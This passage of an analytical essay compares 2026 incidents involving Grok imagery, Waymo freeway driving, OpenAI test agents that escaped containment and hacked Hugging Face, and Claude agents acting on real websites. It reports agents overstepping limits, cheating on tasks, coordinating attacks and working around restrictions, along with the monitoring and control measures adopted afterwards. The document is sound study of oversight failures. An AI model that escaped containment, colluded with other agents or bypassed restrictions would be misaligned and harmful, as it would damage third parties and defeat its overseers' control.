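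Ireland's online safety regulator took the matter up with the European Commission, as the Law Society of Ireland's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026) reports. California began its own inquiry, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. X made a limited concession, saying Grok would stop "undressing" real people in places where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). This left open what Grok would do elsewhere.

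This failure had little to do with the model's opacity. Grok produced what users asked for, and programs that undress people in photographs had existed for years, so xAI could have foreseen the demand. Ofcom is investigating, among other issues, whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service (SCL, *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*, 2026). Ofcom can check that in X's records without examining the model. If X broke the rules, Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (CMS, *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*).

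The model's opacity matters more for the remedy, because X cannot show that its new limits will stop every rewording of a request, though Ofcom can test some rewordings.

The law also left a gap. In February, Ofcom (2026) set out the limits of Britain's Online Safety Act for AI chatbots. The act mainly covers search engines and services on which users share material with one another. Ofcom could investigate X because it is a social network, but a chatbot that makes the same picture in a private conversation may fall outside the act, even if it uses the same model.

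### Waymo's cars on California's freeways

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In April and May 2026, its cars drove into closed construction zones in 13 reported incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026). One passenger wrote in a post quoted by SFist (2026) that his car had "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police. Waymo paused freeway rides in May and in June filed a recall, which for a driverless car usually means a software update. It resumed freeway rides in Phoenix on 29 July, with other cities to follow, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

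On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

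The DMV could act within a week because Waymo needs a DMV permit to operate. As with Cruise in 2023, the department did not first have to explain the cars' mistakes. It also did not have to wait for an injury. Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The department called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" because the cars had repeatedly driven into zones where people were working. Waymo's good safety record on city streets was little help because it does not cover freeways.

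The order did not become public until 17 November. By then Waymo had also stopped freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no power. On 20 November Waymo announced two recalls, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other concerning cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless cars, and one of the faults still had no fix by 30 November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

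Waymo had the most detailed information, in its cars' recordings, but it could not keep the problem secret because passengers, construction workers and police officers saw what the cars did. Mandatory reporting may have done less to expose the problem. Companies must report crashes to the federal road safety regulator, and the California State Assembly counted 927 such reports in a year, but companies may not have to report a car that drives through a closure without hitting anything.

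The DMV said that restrictions and fixes after similar incidents on 18 May had not prevented a repeat (KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*). Waymo had wrongly judged the cars ready to return to freeways. Outsiders cannot tell whether the software misjudged a new kind of closure or Waymo's engineers overlooked an ordinary one.

The DMV now wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). By the rule of three, Waymo would need to handle about 3,000 closures without a mistake to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its cars mishandle fewer than one in 1,000. It can collect some of this evidence during the ban, because it is still testing on freeways with trained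 specialists behind the wheel. It could also stage closures on a test track, as long as they resemble real ones.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The tests involved an experimental research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of a model that the company sells. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. The models escaped and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to their tasks.

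The agents had shown similar behaviour for weeks. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note asking other agents for help |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices some of this |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
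| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI finds that they have taken over an internal service |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests after repairs |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown party |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

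Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it. It pieced together more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but could not tell which model had caused them. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but had not linked them to an attack. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The two companies made the connection three days later, when OpenAI found stolen login details that Hugging Face had already replaced.

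The internal team saw the first signs about 46 days before the break-in, and the on-call staff were alerted two weeks before it. On 5 July the people in charge of the response did not realise that agents were communicating with one another, or understand why it mattered. They treated the outage as a security fault, repaired it and let the tests continue. Staff at OpenAI knew enough to justify stopping the tests, but the people who would have had to make that decision did not.

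#### Three causes

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the intrusion to the models' behaviour, missing safeguards and a slow response. The behaviour is the most relevant to opacity. According to OpenAI, training had rewarded some forms of cheating, such as searching for hidden files, so the research model probably learned to cheat more. Some of the tasks may also have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

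Many agents carried on for days after they had a correct answer. They had read about the test online and wrongly believed that its scoring program would also check how they had found the answer. The later attacks on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores. A company might guess that a persistent model will cheat on an impossible task, but it would be unlikely to predict that agents would continue their attacks after they had a correct answer.

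The agents also behaved differently, although most ran on the same research model. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and refused to take part. A second doubted that it had permission but went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Testing only a few copies could therefore have made the model look either safe or dangerous.

OpenAI had good reason to remove some safeguards for these tests, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. But removing them left it more dependent on containment, which failed. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around the public ChatGPT made the models over 100 times less likely to attack the systems they ran on. It also had not applied its monitoring of written reasoning to these tests.

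OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever it trains or tests one at least as capable with tools as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the choice made on 27 June, when the test continued because nobody had seen enough reason to stop it. In August the company was also delaying its largest planned training run until it had more evidence that its models were safe to train further.

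OpenAI also commissioned an outside review, but asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. That period excludes the signs in May, the alert on 27 June and the outage. The reviewers could study how the agents attacked, but OpenAI did not ask them to judge why it had missed so many warnings.

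#### Authorities and laws

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's account of its initial response mentions Hugging Face, other affected companies and outside specialists, but no public authority. California's SB 53 did not require a report because the agents had not caused death or injury. The main American hacking law fits the incident poorly because it is aimed at people who intentionally enter computers without permission. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

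OpenAI halted the tests around 20 July and ended all training and use of the research model on 25 July. No regulator had ordered it to stop.

On 16 November California sued OpenAI under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI says that it has published a detailed report, notified the organisations affected and worked constructively with the attorney general. It also says that every major AI company has this problem, but that may be a stronger reason to expect lawsuits against its rivals than to think its own precautions were adequate.

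The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous (Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI could not have predicted which company its agents would attack or how, but a developer that knows its models are unpredictable can foresee that it will need strong containment.

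The penalties would be small if the court counted each incident as one violation. At $2,500 per violation, each defendant would pay $200,000 for 80 incidents. A court order on how OpenAI may test its models would matter far more, and so might a precedent requiring companies to answer a state's questions about such incidents.

### Claude's actions on real websites

Anthropic's agents also acted outside their tests, at first because people had set the tests up incorrectly. The company searched 481 million transcripts and found four models that had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The models had wrongly been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The same outside partner built the tests in all four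 cases. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected.

In response, Anthropic built a program that watches for models trying to break out of a test or unexpectedly gaining internet access. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the program blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person.

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported more incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal.

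The police had marked the tip as spam and had no obvious way to know that an AI system had written it. Only Anthropic had the transcript, and about two months passed before Anthropic found the tip and told the police. According to Fortune, the police called that delay "unacceptable". This tip did no apparent harm, but a more convincing one could have sent detectives after an innocent person long before Anthropic found it.

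An agent that fills in a public form looks much like an ordinary visitor. If it already has permission to use the internet, it does not need to escape, so a program that looks for escapes would probably miss it. It also does not have to be especially capable. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and laws that cover only the largest models might not apply to similar incidents elsewhere.

No authority ordered a change here either. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal tests, which should stop such accidents during testing. However, an agent that works only with copies of websites may behave differently on real ones, and may more easily recognise that it is being tested.

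### What better understanding would have changed

| | Grok images | Waymo on freeways | Hugging Face | Claude on websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | Users and researchers | Passengers, police, online viewers | OpenAI staff in part, then Hugging Face | Anthropic |
| Time to a restriction | About 3 weeks | 6 days in November, after a failed repair | About 8 weeks from the first signs | About 2 months for the false tip |
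| Who held the information | The public and X | Waymo, with many witnesses | OpenAI and Hugging Face, each in part | Anthropic |
| Who could order a change | Several regulators | California DMV | Clearly only OpenAI | Clearly only Anthropic |
| What changed | Limits on the Grok account | Freeway ban, national pause, recalls | More monitoring, stricter isolation | No live internet in internal tests |

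One way to separate the causes is to ask what each company would have gained from a perfect tool for explaining its system. xAI would have gained little, because it could have known without one that Grok would undress people in images on request. Waymo might have learned that its fix was incomplete before its cars returned to freeways. OpenAI and Anthropic might have discovered their models' tendency to get around obstacles and trained them to stop and ask for help instead.

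But OpenAI had already seen some of this behaviour and let the tests continue. An explanation of the model would have been another warning, useful only if it reached someone with the authority to stop the tests. Anthropic's two-month delay also had little to do with understanding its model, since the transcript recorded what Claude had done.

Several other failures were ordinary security failures. A test environment had a connection it should not have had, and agents shared login details for an internal service. Better security would have reduced the harm even without a better understanding of the models. These cases support Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to limit what an agent can reach, though OpenAI's agents got past some of the limits by finding previously unknown flaws. Engineers therefore need several independent barriers, and someone has to watch for agents that get past the first.

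The clearest difference between the incidents was in who had the authority to intervene. California's DMV already licensed Waymo and could restrict its cars within days. Nobody outside the companies had equivalent power over the agents, and officials learned what had happened mostly from the companies' own reports.

These incidents show that companies were slow to act on evidence that was easy to read. They are a biased sample, however, because each involved behaviour that somebody could see. If a model had concealed its aims well enough, the incident might have gone unnoticed. We therefore cannot tell from these cases how often opacity hides a failure completely, which is what worries Amodei most.

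### The call for an international agreement

OpenAI described the Hugging Face intrusion as a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. In the United States, politicians responded with the Sanders and Casar bill and California's lawsuit. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed that countries agree humans must always stay in control of AI. In a statement from his office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction.

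Britain will chair the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027 and wants to use the role to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". The agreement would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham will also lead a new Cabinet committee on the subject.

None of the four incidents involved AI improving itself, so the proposals on disclosure and independent checks fit them better than Burnham's warning does. A duty to disclose incidents could have brought outsiders in after the outage of 5 July, six days before agents broke into Hugging Face. But the duty would have to cover failures that have not yet injured anyone, and someone with the power to act on the reports would have to receive them.

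The G20 is a sensible place to seek agreement because its members include the United States and China. But it has no inspectors and its declarations do not bind members, so each country would still need its own laws. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated international principles should come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had asked in September for a bill. A common standard might save companies from conflicting rules. But if the negotiations are slow, Britain's AI Security Institute will keep testing frontier models without any power to stop their release.

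The term "human control" will also need a definition that works inside a company. On 27 June, people at OpenAI received an alert, investigated it and advised that the test could continue. They were in control in the sense that they could have asked for it to stop. To prevent the intrusion, an agreement would have had to specify which signs require a company to stop a test, who decides, and who outside the company must hear about it.
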